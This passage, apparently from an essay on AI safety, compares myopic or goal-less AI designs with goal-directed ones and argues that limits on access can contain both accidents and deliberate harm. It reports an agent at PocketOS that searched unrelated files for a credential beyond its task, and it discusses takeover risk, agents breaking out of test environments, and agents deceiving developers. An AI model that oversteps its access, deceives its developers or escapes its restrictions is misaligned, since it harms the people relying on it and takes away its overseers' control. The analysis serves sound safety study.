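They could add that a takeover would be far worse than any accident. If an AI with long-term goals had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. That is a hundred times the harm from errors in the live system.

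Both points seem right, so the argument from access is a weak objection to the designs themselves. It applies to a company that hears a system has no reason to deceive anyone and concludes that it can safely connect the system to its live database.

Accidents are also usually easier to end than attacks, because nobody is trying to keep them going. A myopic system has less reason to resist being switched off, so people can stop it sooner and limit the damage even from an honest mistake.

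Some accidents happen too quickly for this to help. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and Lobstar Wilde made a single payment that generally can't be reversed without the recipient's agreement. In Baltimore County, the school cancelled the alert almost immediately, but the police still came.

Myopia might also stop a system from seeking more access, which would be valuable if escapes cause most of the harm. A system that pursues only its current task has no reason to seek access for later use, but it may still seek access that helps with that task. The agent at PocketOS looked for a token to finish its current job, and nothing suggests that it was planning further ahead.

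A method like MONA might have prevented that search if the overseer had disapproved of looking through unrelated files for credentials. A system that only makes predictions would not have searched, though an agent acting on its predictions might have.

Ordinary engineering and regulation may not prevent enough accidents for AI researchers to concentrate only on goals. Railway began delaying deletions and Replit separated its customers' databases soon after their accidents. But knowing about a danger did not always prevent the next accident. Knight's loss came 21 months after the SEC adopted its market access rule, and CrowdStrike's outage came 17 years after a faulty Symantec update crashed customers' machines.

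### How myopia could make accidents worse

A system that gives no weight to anything after its episode has no reason of its own to avoid harm that appears later. Suppose an agent earns 1 point today for freeing disk space, and the quickest way is to delete an old backup. There is a 5 per cent chance that the company will need the backup next month, and losing it would then cost 100 points, so the expected loss is 5 points. If the agent gives next month a weight of *w* compared with today, deleting the backup is worth

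1 − 5*w*

A completely myopic agent, which gives next month no weight, always deletes it. An agent keeps it if it gives next month more than a fifth of the weight it gives today.

An overseer who thinks about next month can correct this by withholding approval, as in MONA, but only if the overseer realises that the backup might matter. Giving the agent itself some concern for the future would also protect the backup, but it could give the agent a reason to deceive its developers.

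A reputation for safety could do more damage than this indifference if it led people to give a system wider access. In the invented example, suppose a company keeps an agent with goals in the test environment because it doesn't trust it, but trusts a goal-less agent with the live system. Even if one in ten of the first agent's deliberate attempts breaks through, its expected harm is about $1 million a year, compared with $100 million for the goal-less agent.

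There seems to be no direct evidence of this happening with AI designed to be myopic or goal-less. CrowdStrike's outage is a partial parallel, since the company cited its earlier successful releases as one reason for sending out the July file. If something similar happened with a safer AI, the AI's design would not be at fault, but its users could still end up worse off.

### What limits on access can replace

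A limit on access works whatever the AI is trying to do, provided the AI cannot get around it. If someone gives an AI a separate trading account that holds $500 and cannot borrow or take on other debts, they can lose at most $500, whether the AI misreads an instruction or loses the money on purpose. They don't need to trust the AI's goals or competence to rely on that maximum.

Limits on what a system can do are also easier to check than its goals. Sharkey and colleagues think it is probably easier to show that a system can do something dangerous, which takes one example, than to show what it tends to do, which takes tests in a representative range of situations. Checking that a system is really myopic requires the second kind of evidence. Finding out what an access token permits should usually be simpler, although the token's owner may still miss what the system could do through other programs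 and people.

Their main recommendation is an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, for example by giving it new tools, more users or fewer restrictions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them. Under either approach, connecting a trusted predictor to a company's update servers would require a new assessment, even if nobody had changed the model.

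Limits on an AI cannot make its answers correct. An AI that can only write text may still give a bad answer to a person who uses that answer where it has more effect, as happened with the hurricane graphic. Limits also cannot replace safe goals in a system that can get around those limits.

Some jobs also need a powerful access point. A state's warning office must be able to alert the whole state about a missile, and a security company must be able to update all its customers' computers. Staged rollouts, automatic limits and second approvals reduce the damage a mistake can do there, but they take time and let some errors through. An AI doing one of these jobs would have to make very few mistakes, and if it were capable enough to escape its restrictions, its owners would also need good reason to trust its goals.
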